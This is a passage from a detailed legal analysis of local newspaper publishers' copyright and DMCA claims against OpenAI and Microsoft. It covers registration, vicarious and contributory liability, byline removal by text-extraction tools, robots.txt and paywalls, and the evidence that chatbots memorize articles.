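The motion asks the court to punish OpenAI for misleading it. The News Plaintiffs argue that OpenAI could search the data all along, because it had already built tools to find their articles in it. The tools were part of Project Giraffe, an internal effort to stop the models from repeating copyrighted text. The main evidence is April 2026 testimony from Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee. A lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

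Outsiders cannot easily check this because the public version of the testimony is largely blacked out, as The New York Times (2026) acknowledged in reporting on its own case. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Giraffe tool did not do what the plaintiffs were asking for. In August 2026 it accused them of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also argued that the plaintiffs' sanctions motion treats routine practice in a large case as misconduct (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

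Both sides could be partly right, since a tool for finding articles that a model might repeat may not be suited to counting every page from a given website. But the court had already faulted OpenAI for Monaco's poor preparation for the first round of testimony and for objections from OpenAI's side that obstructed the questioning. It ordered a second round.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told the two sides in July to propose a schedule for their written arguments, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). No ruling on the sanctions motion appears to have followed, and OpenAI's list of notable filings and orders, which has entries up to 30 October, includes none. The larger questions in the older news cases were also still open on 2 November, when Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*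 (2026) reported that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide claims or defences without a trial.

The findings the News Plaintiffs seek in the motion concern ChatGPT's records of its conversations with users, so winning it would not establish what is in the training data. On the training data, they ask mainly for the cost of their lawyers' and experts' time, including time in the sandbox.

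The dispute still matters to the 35 local publishers. If OpenAI can search its training data by website, they can stop relying on C4 and ask OpenAI to count the material from their own domains. If it cannot, they may have to pay experts to search the data in a sandbox, as the Times did.

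## The copyright infringement claims and why only five publishers bring them

Only five of the 35 publishers have infringement claims in this suit, because only those five are suing over registered works. The other 30 would have no such claim here even if a complete search of OpenAI's training data found their articles.

### The registration rule

Section 411(a) of the Copyright Act generally bars the owner of a US work from suing for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. The Supreme Court held in 2019 in Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com, a dispute over news articles, that the owner must wait for the Office to act on the application. Some courts had previously allowed owners to sue as soon as they applied. After registration, the owner can also sue over earlier copying, although registering late limits the damages available.

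This rule suits books better than newspapers. A novelist might file once for several years' work, but a newsroom that publishes 30 items a day produces nearly 11,000 a year. The Copyright Office lets newspapers register issues in groups instead of filing for every story, and in 2024 it added a group option for news websites. Newspapers still have to keep filing, because each registration covers only one batch.

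The website option became available years after OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-3. A paper that wanted to protect its stories in 2018 would probably have registered its printed issues. Many small papers presumably saw little point in doing so, because few people who copied their stories had enough money to be worth suing.

### Who registered and who did not

The five registered publishers together have about 657 employees, roughly 16% of the plaintiffs' total. They range from H.S. Gere, with about 35, to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, with 265. Ogden, the largest employer among the plaintiffs, is not one of them, so the cost of filing can't fully explain which publishers registered.

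Even papers with the same owner differ in whether they claim infringement. Of Newspapers of New England's three subsidiaries, H.S. Gere and Newspapers of New Hampshire are suing for infringement, but the publisher of the Greenfield Recorder in Massachusetts is not. WEHCO has papers across Arkansas and in Chattanooga, Tennessee, but only its Arkansas Democrat-Gazette subsidiary brings the infringement counts.

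Eagle Urban Media, which publishes the Brooklyn Daily Eagle, is missing from those counts even though the plaintiffs say it "owns registered copyrighted works". They do not list any of those works or explain why Eagle is not suing over them. The reason is probably not a lack of evidence from the public text collections, since Eagle has slightly more tokens than H.S. Gere in both C4 and OpenWebText. Its registrations may cover the wrong years or material that never appeared on its website, or the lawyers may not have had the records ready in time.

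The publishers have reserved the right to add registered works belonging to any of the 35 if they learn that OpenAI or Microsoft copied them. Eagle could then ask to join the infringement counts. The other publishers could in principle register old stories now and ask to join too, though they would face the limits on damages and might face arguments that they waited too long.

### Matching the printed paper to the web page

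The registrations appear to cover mainly printed newspapers, but the defendants allegedly copied web pages. The publishers connect the two in paragraph 201 of their complaint, where they say that the five publishers with registrations routinely put articles from the print edition online and have also posted articles from older editions. They describe the electronic versions as "substantially the same" as the printed ones.

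This link is legally reasonable. Copyright protection is the same in print and online, so a publisher does not normally need to register the same text again when it posts it online. Registering a newspaper issue also generally covers the stories in it that the publisher fully owns.

Proving the link will take more work because a general practice does not show what happened to a particular story. Suppose the Concord Monitor printed a report on a school budget in 2018 and posted it the same day. Its owner would have to find the registration for that issue and show that a staff reporter wrote the story or that the paper otherwise owned it. The owner would then compare the printed and online texts and look for the online version in OpenAI's data. Software could do much of this if the paper has kept a good digital archive.

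Some stories will drop out of the infringement claims. A breaking-news story that never appeared in print would need its own registration. If a story ran to 900 words online and 500 in print, the print registration would not cover the extra material.

The registration dates also affect which claims the five can bring. Registrations from 2018 could support a claim about GPT-3's training data, but not a claim that ChatGPT fetched and copied a story published last month. The publishers give the number of registered works and their registration dates in lists attached as exhibits, not in the body of the complaint.

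These gaps are unlikely to get the claim dismissed. On a motion to dismiss, a judge accepts a plaintiff's factual allegations as true if they are plausible, and it is plausible that newspapers post their printed stories online. The gaps will matter more later, when the five publishers must prove infringement for each work.

### The acts alleged in Count I

To win on Count I, a publisher must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant did something section 106 of the Copyright Act reserves to the owner, such as copying the work, adapting it, distributing copies to the public or displaying it publicly. The publishers cite section 106 as a whole without specifying which right each alleged act infringed, but this is mostly clear from their allegations.

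| Act alleged | Against | Main rights involved | What the publishers must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering articles from websites and existing collections | OpenAI and Microsoft | Copying | Registered articles were in the collections, and the defendant put them there |
| Storing and processing the articles during training | OpenAI and Microsoft jointly | Copying | Training produced copies that lasted long enough to count |
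| Holding models that have memorized the articles | OpenAI and Microsoft jointly | Copying, perhaps adapting | The text of registered articles can be recovered from the model |
| Giving users text from the articles | OpenAI for ChatGPT, Microsoft for Copilot | Copying, adapting, distributing, displaying | Answers contained protected wording from registered articles |

The copying involved in gathering training data should be the easiest to prove against OpenAI. The company has described how it collected WebText and filtered Common Crawl. Saving a page to a server makes a copy, whatever happens to it afterwards and even if Common Crawl had already copied the page. Finding registered articles among the saved pages will be harder.

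The claim that Microsoft infringed copyright by gathering articles is weaker than the claim against OpenAI. The publishers say Microsoft took part in the scraping, but their specific evidence is about OpenAI's methods. They allege only on information and belief that Microsoft helped build the training collections, and they argue that it is responsible whether or not it chose their articles. Courts in New York generally hold a company directly liable only if its own deliberate act made the copy, so supplying a machine on which somebody else makes copies is usually not enough.

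Under the Copyright Act, a copy must last for "more than transitory duration". During training, the prepared collection of text stays in storage while software reads from it, sometimes several times. OpenAI could argue that copies on a chip are too brief to count, since a chip may hold a given batch of text for only a moment, but that argument would not cover the stored collection. Turning the words into tokens should not help OpenAI much either, because a computer can turn the tokens back into words.

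A trained model is harder to classify. The Act's definition of a copy covers an object from which a work can be perceived "with the aid of a machine". The publishers have a good argument that the model contains a copy of an article if ChatGPT can reproduce most of it when prompted with its opening lines, but not if the article only made the model slightly better at writing about school boards. This part of Count I therefore depends on showing that the model memorized the publishers' articles, which they infer largely from tests on other newspapers' articles.

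If the publishers succeed on this point, their claim would extend beyond the collections OpenAI assembled years ago and the original training run to the models that the companies are running now. Each time OpenAI or Microsoft installed such a model on another server, it would make another copy of the articles inside it.

To show that the chatbot's answers to users infringe, the publishers need examples that reproduce a reporter's wording. A two-line summary of a council vote would rarely infringe. In April 2025, Judge Stein dismissed similar claims, the "abridgment" claims that the Center for Investigative Reporting had brought against OpenAI, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*. The local publishers complain of close paraphrases as well as verbatim passages, and the claims about paraphrases look more vulnerable.

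The companies did not ask Judge Stein at that stage to reject the central claim that copying news articles for training infringes copyright. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp*, describes only a narrower, unsuccessful challenge by OpenAI to claims about conduct more than three years old. Count I will probably survive the opening stage for the same reason. The companies' main defense to it is fair use, which they can raise against any of the four acts.

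### Microsoft's responsibility under Count II

Under Count II, the five registered publishers could hold Microsoft vicariously liable even if OpenAI made all the copies. They must prove that Microsoft had the right and ability to control the infringement and benefited from it financially and directly, but not that Microsoft knew about it. CALI's *Indirect Infringement*, a chapter of a copyright casebook, gives the example of a department store owner who was liable for counterfeit goods that a business operating in the store sold without the owner's knowledge.

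To show that Microsoft had control, the publishers rely mostly on the supercomputer it built for OpenAI's exclusive use on Azure, its cloud computing service. Microsoft announced the machine in 2020. It had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training, and ranked among the five most powerful publicly known systems in the world. The publishers allege that Microsoft ran this system, helped design OpenAI's models and supervised their training, and so could have stopped the infringement.

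Microsoft could use some of the publishers' own evidence to argue that OpenAI decided what went into the training data. The publishers quote Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, saying in 2023 that Microsoft builds the infrastructure to train the models, while OpenAI is "innovating on the algorithms and the training of these frontier models." The publishers also say that OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 at Microsoft's behest. That suggests Microsoft had real influence over OpenAI, but it doesn't necessarily mean Microsoft had a right to inspect the training data or remove a newspaper's articles.

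The contracts between the two companies would be better evidence. The publishers would have a much stronger argument if Microsoft could audit OpenAI's data or cut off OpenAI's access to its computers when OpenAI broke the law. Their argument would be weaker if Microsoft had promised to run whatever OpenAI sent it, except in an emergency.

The publishers have several arguments that Microsoft benefited financially. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and about $13 billion altogether. In February 2023 it put OpenAI's models into Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, which it bundles with some Office subscriptions. It also earned more than $75 billion from Azure in its 2025 financial year, but that figure covers all of Azure's customers and is weak evidence of any gain from the newspapers' articles.

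The complaint is inconsistent about Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. In one passage, the publishers say Microsoft will receive 75% of the profits of one OpenAI company until it recovers its investment, and then own 49% of that company. In another, they put its stake at about 27%. The first arrangement may predate OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Either way, Microsoft has a large interest in OpenAI's success.

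Copilot is probably the publishers' best evidence of a direct benefit, because Microsoft earns money from a product that contains the models. Microsoft may reply that customers pay for a useful assistant, not for text taken from five newspaper companies. The internet provider Cox made a similar argument successfully in Cox v. Sony, a music piracy case in which an appeals court found that Cox had not profited from its subscribers' infringement and so was not vicariously liable. But Cox did not sell a product made with the pirated songs, while the publishers say Microsoft sells one made with their articles.

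Microsoft (2026) previewed another argument on 4 September, in a brief against a group of book authors suing it before Judge Stein. It said its supercomputer could train models on licensed or public-domain works just as well as on infringing copies. That may help against a claim that Microsoft intended OpenAI to infringe, but it helps less against Count II, because vicarious liability generally does not depend on intent or on whether a service has lawful uses. Microsoft has a simpler defence if OpenAI's copying was fair use, since there would then be no infringement for Microsoft to be liable for.

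Count II is worded much like the New York Times's suit. In 2023 the Times alleged that Microsoft "controlled, directed, and profited from the infringement" by several OpenAI companies, and the local publishers repeat that phrase. None of the motions in Loeb & Loeb's summary of the April 2025 ruling challenged vicarious liability, so the claim's survival in the Times case is little evidence of its strength.

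Count II also covers OpenAI's parent and holding companies. Some of these entities probably never copied an article, since their alleged role was to own and direct other companies. The publishers may find control easier to prove against them than against Microsoft. However, the publishers name seven OpenAI entities in the count's heading and only five in its final paragraph, which omits OpenAI GP and the public benefit corporation. They could fix this inconsistency by amending the complaint.

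### Why there is no contributory infringement count

The New York Times also accused Microsoft of contributory infringement, but the local publishers do not. Contributory infringement is another way to hold a company responsible for somebody else's copying, based on what the company did to help or encourage the infringement rather than on control and profit.

When the New York Times sued in 2023, New York courts recognised three forms of contributory infringement, which the Times listed in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026): encouraging the infringement, supplying a product tailored to it, or knowing about it and making a material contribution. The Times relied on material contribution, arguing that Microsoft had helped OpenAI infringe and, alternatively, that both companies had helped ChatGPT's users infringe.

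Judge Stein let these claims go ahead in April 2025. The Times had submitted more than 100 pages of allegedly infringing answers, and he said that these, combined with widely publicised examples, made infringement by users plausible. He also found it plausible that the companies knew or should have known about the infringement, partly because the Times had warned them before suing. The companies argued that their products had substantial lawful uses. He declined to dismiss the claims on that ground, in part because the companies had an ongoing relationship with their users and had allegedly built the products from the plaintiffs' work.

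The Supreme Court changed the law on 25 March 2026, when it decided Cox v. Sony. Sony and other music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers shared pirated songs. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records that Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the result.

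Under the new test, a company that provides a service is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can show intent by proving that the company actively encouraged infringement, or that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Continuing to serve customers the company knows are infringing is not enough. The law professor Ochoa (2026) concluded in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority had seemingly rejected the older test, under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

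The local publishers sued three months after that decision. Cox is very probably the main reason they left out a contributory infringement claim, although they do not say so. They allege that Microsoft knew, or chose not to know, that OpenAI was training on copyrighted material, and that it supplied the computers anyway. Those facts would have fitted the old test well, but after Cox they would not support a contributory claim alone.

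The decision only partly explains the omission, because the publishers could still have alleged that Microsoft encouraged OpenAI to infringe or built a system tailored to infringement. But they would have needed evidence of Microsoft's intent, and they had not yet seen any of its internal documents. A claim based on infringement by users would also have been difficult without examples of ChatGPT reproducing their own articles. Count II was easier to bring because the Supreme Court reviewed only contributory liability in Cox and left the law on vicarious liability unchanged.

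### The August 2026 ruling

The newspapers that had sued earlier did have Microsoft's documents and tried to use them. On 25 June, a day after the local publishers sued, the Times asked to replace its contributory claim against Microsoft with claims based on the two theories still available after Cox. The New York Daily News and its sister papers made a similar request (Daily News, 2026).

Judge Stein refused both requests on 6 August. MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026) quoted him as saying that the newspapers had not shown good cause for changing their claims "at this late stage". According to Microsoft's account of the order, he reasoned that the newspapers could have used both theories from the beginning, since both were available before Cox, and that adding them now would require more evidence about Microsoft's intentions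 and the services it gave OpenAI. The Times had argued that it needed no further evidence.

In the same order, Judge Stein permanently dismissed the newspapers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft materially contributed to infringement by users. The newspapers had already agreed to drop those claims against OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Ziff Davis also gave up its contributory claim, but Judge Stein left open the possibility that it could bring new claims about some later models, including GPT-5.

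Microsoft then asked the remaining plaintiffs to withdraw their contributory claims against it. The Times and the Daily News group did so, but the book authors refused, which led to Microsoft's September brief. The book authors argue that a supercomputer Microsoft built specially for OpenAI counts as tailored to infringement. Microsoft replies that it tailored the machine to training language models, which is not always infringement. Microsoft's reading seems closer to the Supreme Court's test.

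The August ruling does not prevent the local publishers from making a similar claim. Judge Stein turned the Times down because it waited until late in a case that began in 2023, not because he found that Microsoft did nothing to encourage infringement. The local publishers' case is new, and federal courts allow changes to a complaint much more freely early on. The publishers would still need facts to support the claim, and the Times blacked out most of the relevant passages in the public version of its request.

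In the one allegation that remains readable, the Times said the main purpose of certain Microsoft services was to download copyrighted works, including its own, and give OpenAI copies for training. If Microsoft did the same with the local papers' articles, the five registered publishers could use evidence of that copying under Count I without adding a contributory infringement claim, because Microsoft would have made the copies itself.

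## The claim that all the publishers bring: removal of bylines and copyright notices

Count III is the only claim that 30 of the 35 publishers bring. The law professor Crouch (2024), in *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, called claims of this kind some of the weakest that copyright owners have brought against AI companies. Several have survived anyway, and on 4 December 2026 a federal appeals court revived one that a trial judge had dismissed.

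### What the publishers must prove

Congress passed section 1202 in 1998, partly because people were stripping credits and notices from works to save bandwidth, according to the law firm Skadden (2024). Congress thought that keeping these details would show who made and owned a work and help owners track its use and license it.

The publishers sue under paragraph (b)(1) of the section, which covers removal. For each article, they must prove that:

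- the article carried copyright management information, such as a title, byline or copyright notice;
- OpenAI removed or altered that information without permission;
- OpenAI did so intentionally; and
- OpenAI knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement.

Proving that the removal was intentional does not prove the last point. For example, a magazine designer might deliberately crop a photographer's name out of a picture because the column is too narrow. If the magazine has a licence to print the picture, it may have no reason to expect that anyone will infringe.

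The federal appeals court in New York said in 2020, in a case about a photograph, Mango v. BuzzFeed, that the infringement can be the defendant's own. The publishers can therefore argue both that OpenAI hid its own copying and that it made infringement easier for ChatGPT's users.

The registration rule does not apply to this claim because removing a byline is a separate violation from copyright infringement. The 30 publishers without infringement claims must still connect the removal to an infringement, but copying an unregistered article can also infringe copyright. Ogden's large share of the tokens in C4 could therefore help its claim.

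### What the extraction tools do to an article

The publishers' example is the Long Island Herald article about the Valley Stream North seniors. Its web page is a long file of HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. The headline, byline, copyright notice and terms are scattered through the file.

To build WebText, OpenAI used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, that extract the story from such a file. As Richner Communications and the other publishers point out, Dragnet's creators wrote in 2013 that the goal was to separate a page's main content from menus, advertising and "copyright notices and the like". Dragnet would therefore leave out the Herald's notice and terms, as well as the headline and byline if it did not identify them as part of the main text.

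Newspaper drops notices and terms too, but its users can choose to extract the title and author. The publishers believe OpenAI chose not to, because Dragnet generally did not extract those details and OpenAI wanted consistent data. If they are right, the extracted Herald story would have started with the reporter's first sentence, with nothing to show who wrote it or which paper published it.

### The evidence for GPT-2 and for later models

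The evidence is best for GPT-2, because OpenAI named the tools it used for WebText and later published a sample of it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Ziff Davis says it found hundreds of its articles in the sample with the full body text, and its own complaint includes copies that lack the notices. The local publishers say they believe WebText contains their articles in the same condition, but they do not say that they searched the sample. Searching it would be an easy way to test the allegation.

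For later models, the publishers mostly argue that OpenAI has never announced a change of method, so it has probably kept using the same or similar tools. That is plausible, but most of GPT-3's training mix came from Common Crawl, which supplies extracted text as well as raw web pages. OpenAI may not have needed Dragnet or Newspaper for that part.

The publishers also attach examples of articles from the Herald and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette as they appear in C4, without headlines, bylines or notices. They conclude from these examples that OpenAI removed this information. The inference is weak because headlines and bylines rarely end in punctuation, so Google's filter for C4 would have dropped most of them regardless of what OpenAI did with its own data.

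OpenAI has since supplied some better evidence in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the older news cases. The memorandum describes scripts that extract readable text from web pages for training, and acknowledges that they may not have extracted some of the details that the news organisations say identify their work. The local publishers could use this to support their claim that the removal continued after GPT-2, though they would still need to show what happened to their own articles.

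### Whether removal from a private dataset injures anyone

OpenAI argued in the older cases that removing a byline from a file the public never sees injures nobody. If so, the claim cannot go ahead, because federal courts hear only cases about a concrete injury. The harm must closely resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognised. In TransUnion v. Ramirez, a 2021 case about mistakes in credit files, the Supreme Court held that people had no such injury if the company had not shown their files to anyone else.

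Judges in the same Manhattan courthouse disagreed about how this applied to news articles. Raw Story and AlterNet, online news organisations with more than 400,000 articles between them, sued OpenAI in February 2024 only over the removal. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed their case that November for lack of a concrete injury, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). She would not let them file a revised complaint.

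Judge Jed Rakoff reached the opposite conclusion in a suit by The Intercept, an investigative news site. Loeb & Loeb (2025) reported that he saw the injury as the same kind of harm courts have long recognised in copyright cases. In his words, the DMCA "adds another stick to the bundle of property rights" that authors already have. ChatGPT Is Eating the World found it odd that he did not mention Judge McMahon's ruling. In the opinion, published by FindLaw, he let The Intercept's removal claim against OpenAI continue but dismissed its claim that the defendants had distributed articles without their identifying details.

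Judge Stein agreed with Judge Rakoff in an April opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025). He said the credit-file case was different because the Supreme Court had compared a false credit report to defamation, which requires publication to someone else. He compared removing a byline to copyright infringement, which a person can commit by making a copy that nobody else sees.

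OpenAI also argued that any lost subscriptions or licence fees had nothing to do with missing bylines. Judge Stein rejected that too, accepting at that stage that the removal could hide OpenAI's infringement and make users less worried about relying on ChatGPT's output. Even so, in June 2025 he declined to reconsider the dismissal of Raw Story's case, which by then had moved to him.

Raw Story and AlterNet appealed. At the hearing on 18 March 2026, one judge was surprised that OpenAI's lawyer could not say whether the company's system had copied Raw Story's articles, as Keller reported in *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* (2026). The answer mattered because copying an article without permission is an ordinary copyright injury.

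The appeals court revived the case on 4 December (Patton, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026) by a vote of two to one (Faisal, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, 2026). Raw Story (2026), writing about its own case, says the court accepted that the alleged text extraction involved unauthorised copying, which courts have traditionally treated as infringement. The judges ordered the trial court to let the two organisations amend their complaint.

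This ruling removes what was probably the biggest early threat to the 30 publishers, because trial judges in Manhattan must follow the appeals court and the local publishers make essentially the same allegation about extraction. It also helps unregistered publishers, who can rely on OpenAI's copying to show that they were injured even though they cannot yet sue over the copying itself. The ruling does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law, and the company could still ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to review it.

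### Excerpts and complete copies

A publisher with an injury must also show that OpenAI removed its bylines or copyright notices. The New York Times argued that if ChatGPT's answers reproduced its articles without these details, OpenAI must have removed them during training. Judge Stein disagreed in April 2025, saying that the answers contained only excerpts, so ChatGPT could have left out bylines that were still in the training copies.

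The judge let the removal claims by the New York Daily News and its sister papers and by the Center for Investigative Reporting continue, because they had described how the tools Dragnet and Newspaper worked. They had also plausibly alleged that OpenAI meant to remove bylines and copyright notices, since it had chosen tools designed to leave them out. The Center also alleged that anyone could have learned what the tools left out from public descriptions of them, and that OpenAI's data scientists would have known.

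None of these plaintiffs had described any removal by Microsoft. They had alleged that Microsoft provided computers and helped develop products, which was not enough. This is probably why the local publishers did not name Microsoft in Count III.

The older plaintiffs also sued under paragraph (b)(3), which forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that somebody has removed its identifying details. Judge Stein dismissed those claims in April because the answers were not complete or nearly complete copies. Many combined the results of several prompts, and most of the Times's examples broke off mid-sentence. He worried that a looser rule could make people liable for quoting part of an article without its byline.

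Ziff Davis did better in December 2025, when Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, let both its removal and distribution claims against OpenAI continue. Ziff Davis had attached what it said were complete copies of its articles, taken from ChatGPT's answers and from the published WebText sample. OpenAI had released that sample under a licence allowing anyone to copy and distribute it. Ziff Davis also pointed out that OpenAI's terms of use purport to transfer ownership of ChatGPT's answers to users, which made the answers look more like distribution than display.

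The table shows how the news organisations' claims have fared so far. Apart from the Raw Story appeal, these were all rulings on whether a case could continue, in which the judge assumed the allegations were true.

| Plaintiff | Removal claim against OpenAI | Distribution claim against OpenAI | Claims against Microsoft under section 1202 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Story and AlterNet | Dismissed in 2024, revived in December 2026 | Not brought | Not brought |
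| The Intercept | Allowed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| New York Times | Dismissed in April 2025 | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Daily News and sister papers | Allowed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Allowed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Ziff Davis | Allowed | Allowed | Not part of the ruling |

(The Times appears to have brought its removal claim back in a later complaint, since OpenAI cites that complaint when answering the claim.)

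The local publishers allege removal of bylines and copyright notices at three points: when OpenAI built its training collections, when ChatGPT searches the web to answer a question, and when a model reproduces text it has memorized. Their account of the training collections closely follows the complaints that succeeded and names the same tools, so it will probably survive an early motion to dismiss.

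The publishers' allegations about ChatGPT's answers are weaker. They say that OpenAI's products drop identifying details "by design", the same phrase the Times used without success, and they offer no examples from their own papers. Answers based on a web search may also include links to the sources. OpenAI has argued that a link can count as copyright management information, because the law's definition includes links to such details. Judge Stein has not decided whether links in ChatGPT's answers count.

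A decision in California may also weaken claims about the models' answers. In September 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a claim by programmers who said that OpenAI's and Microsoft's models produced code similar to theirs without their names or notices. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief on the winning side, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. The decision does not bind judges in New York, and removing bylines from complete articles before training differs from producing similar text.

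### Cleaning text or concealing infringement

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations all asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, according to PPC Land. OpenAI's lawyers made three arguments against the removal claim. The local publishers' newer case is not part of these motions, but the publishers would face the same arguments later.

OpenAI's lawyers say the company was cleaning text, not removing bylines. A model trained on raw HTML would mostly produce HTML, so the scripts keep only the blocks of ordinary language. In their view, losing a copyright notice in the process is a side effect, even if OpenAI knew it would happen. They point out that a 1995 bill would have forbidden "knowingly" removing such details, while the law Congress passed says "intentionally".

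The defense's best precedent is McGucken v. Shutterstock, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 2026. Shutterstock, a photo website, automatically stripped the data attached to every image users uploaded. It presented evidence that it did this mainly to avoid computer viruses and the spread of personal information, not to help anyone infringe. Nobody rebutted that evidence, and the photographer lost. OpenAI's lawyers also cite an August 2026 ruling in California, Beaulier v. Meta, which found that keeping the useful part of a file and discarding the rest was not enough to show intent.

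McGucken is a serious problem for the local publishers because a trial judge in Manhattan has to follow it. Their own explanation for the missing titles and authors, that OpenAI wanted consistent data, has nothing to do with infringement. They also allege another motive, but only "upon information and belief". If ChatGPT had learned to repeat copyright notices, they say, users might have hesitated to use its answers, and publishers might have noticed the copying. Their claim would be much stronger with an internal message showing that someone at OpenAI wanted the notices removed for that reason.

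OpenAI's lawyers say the removal concealed nothing, even if it was intentional. The experts in the older cases found 68 instances of alleged verbatim copying in 108 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them, often because the user had supplied the title or part of the article. OpenAI's lawyers also say that the news organisations' experts never tested whether a model trained with bylines would repeat them accurately.

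These figures do not fully address the local publishers' claim that OpenAI was also hiding its copying from them. But the training collections were mostly private, so a publisher could not have found its articles there even with their bylines intact, and it is hard to see how removing the bylines hid much. The publicly released sample of WebText is an exception.

Timing is also a problem for the publishers, because they must show what OpenAI had reason to know when it removed the details. Their best evidence of removal concerns GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Much of their evidence of what OpenAI knew is more recent, including its 2023 statement to the House of Lords committee and its current promise to cover some customers' costs if ChatGPT's output infringes a copyright. That evidence is more relevant to later models, but the publishers have less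 proof of how OpenAI extracted the text for those models.

OpenAI's remaining argument is that training is fair use, so removing bylines to prepare text for training could not have facilitated or concealed infringement. A federal judge in California accepted this reasoning in June 2025 in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by book authors. The judge thought it would make little sense for Congress to excuse the copying but punish the copier for leaving out boilerplate.

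If Judge Stein agreed, a fair use ruling for OpenAI could defeat most of Count III along with the infringement claims. The publishers might still argue that the removal made it easier for ChatGPT to give users infringing copies, which a ruling that training is fair use would not necessarily cover. But they would need much better evidence about ChatGPT's answers than they have now.

### Paywalls and robots.txt

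The publishers' allegation about paywalls might have supported a claim under section 1201 of the DMCA, which forbids bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. That claim would probably not require registration either, so the 30 publishers could have brought it as a second claim.

They have not explained why they left it out. The most likely reason is that they lack evidence of how anyone got past a particular paywall. If the articles came from Common Crawl, the defendants may not have bypassed any paywalls themselves.

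The publishers mention that Newspaper's features include "avoiding IP blocks", which websites use to refuse requests from particular internet addresses. That could matter if OpenAI used the feature to get into the publishers' sites, but the publishers do not allege that it did.

Ziff Davis had claimed that OpenAI's crawler committed circumvention by ignoring instructions in robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website crawlers may visit. Judge Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025, in what Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* describes as the first ruling of its kind in AI copyright litigation. He wrote that the file controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign does, because a crawler can disregard it. He also found that ignoring a request is not circumvention, which requires something more like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer.

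This reasoning does not rule out a claim about paywalls. A program that bypassed a subscriber login would probably circumvent an access control. Paywalls that only hide the text with a script are harder to classify, because a crawler that never runs the script has not disabled anything. OpenAI could compare such a paywall to robots.txt.

OpenAI now relies on robots.txt for a different purpose. In their September brief, its lawyers argue that the news organisations knew how to block ChatGPT's browsing tool, and that those that did not gave it implied permission to copy their pages. A local paper that left the tool unblocked could face the same argument about retrieval. One that blocked it could use the file as evidence that it had refused permission, though it could not sue OpenAI for circumvention on that basis.

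## Whether the chatbots reproduce the papers' articles

In the body of their complaint, Richner Communications and the 34 other publishers do not quote any answer in which ChatGPT or Copilot copied one of their own articles. They argue that the chatbots probably did copy their articles, because the chatbots copied articles from the New York Times and other news organisations. The infringement claims about memorization and chatbot answers depend on this argument.

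### An argument from other newspapers' tests

News organizations that sued earlier tested ChatGPT's models for their lawsuits. The Times, for example, gave GPT-4 the opening of an article and compared the continuation with the published text. The local publishers say such tests sometimes produced hundreds of words verbatim from one article in a single answer. They argue that OpenAI trained the same models on a great deal of the local papers' writing, so the models would have copied local articles too "if prompted to do so".

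The publishers believe OpenAI has since withdrawn the versions of ChatGPT that gave those answers, which would explain why they present no tests of their own. They say any further information is "solely in OpenAI's possession".

That may be enough to survive an early motion to dismiss, but it is weak evidence. A model memorizes only some of its training text, so the Times's results do not show whether a chatbot would reproduce a story from the Rye Record.

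The publishers could also have tested at least one older model, GPT-2, which anyone can still run because OpenAI released it under an open licence. They could have given it the start of an article and checked whether it reproduced the rest. If it had, they would have had an example of their own, though a failure would prove little about GPT-4, which is far more capable.

The local publishers may also be able to test the withdrawn versions. Experts for the earlier plaintiffs tested GPT models that the public cannot use, so a court could presumably give the local publishers similar access. The News Plaintiffs also say that in Project Giraffe, OpenAI sorted Times articles by how likely its models were to repeat them. If the same method works on any text, OpenAI could use it on the local papers' articles.

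### Why models memorize some articles and not others

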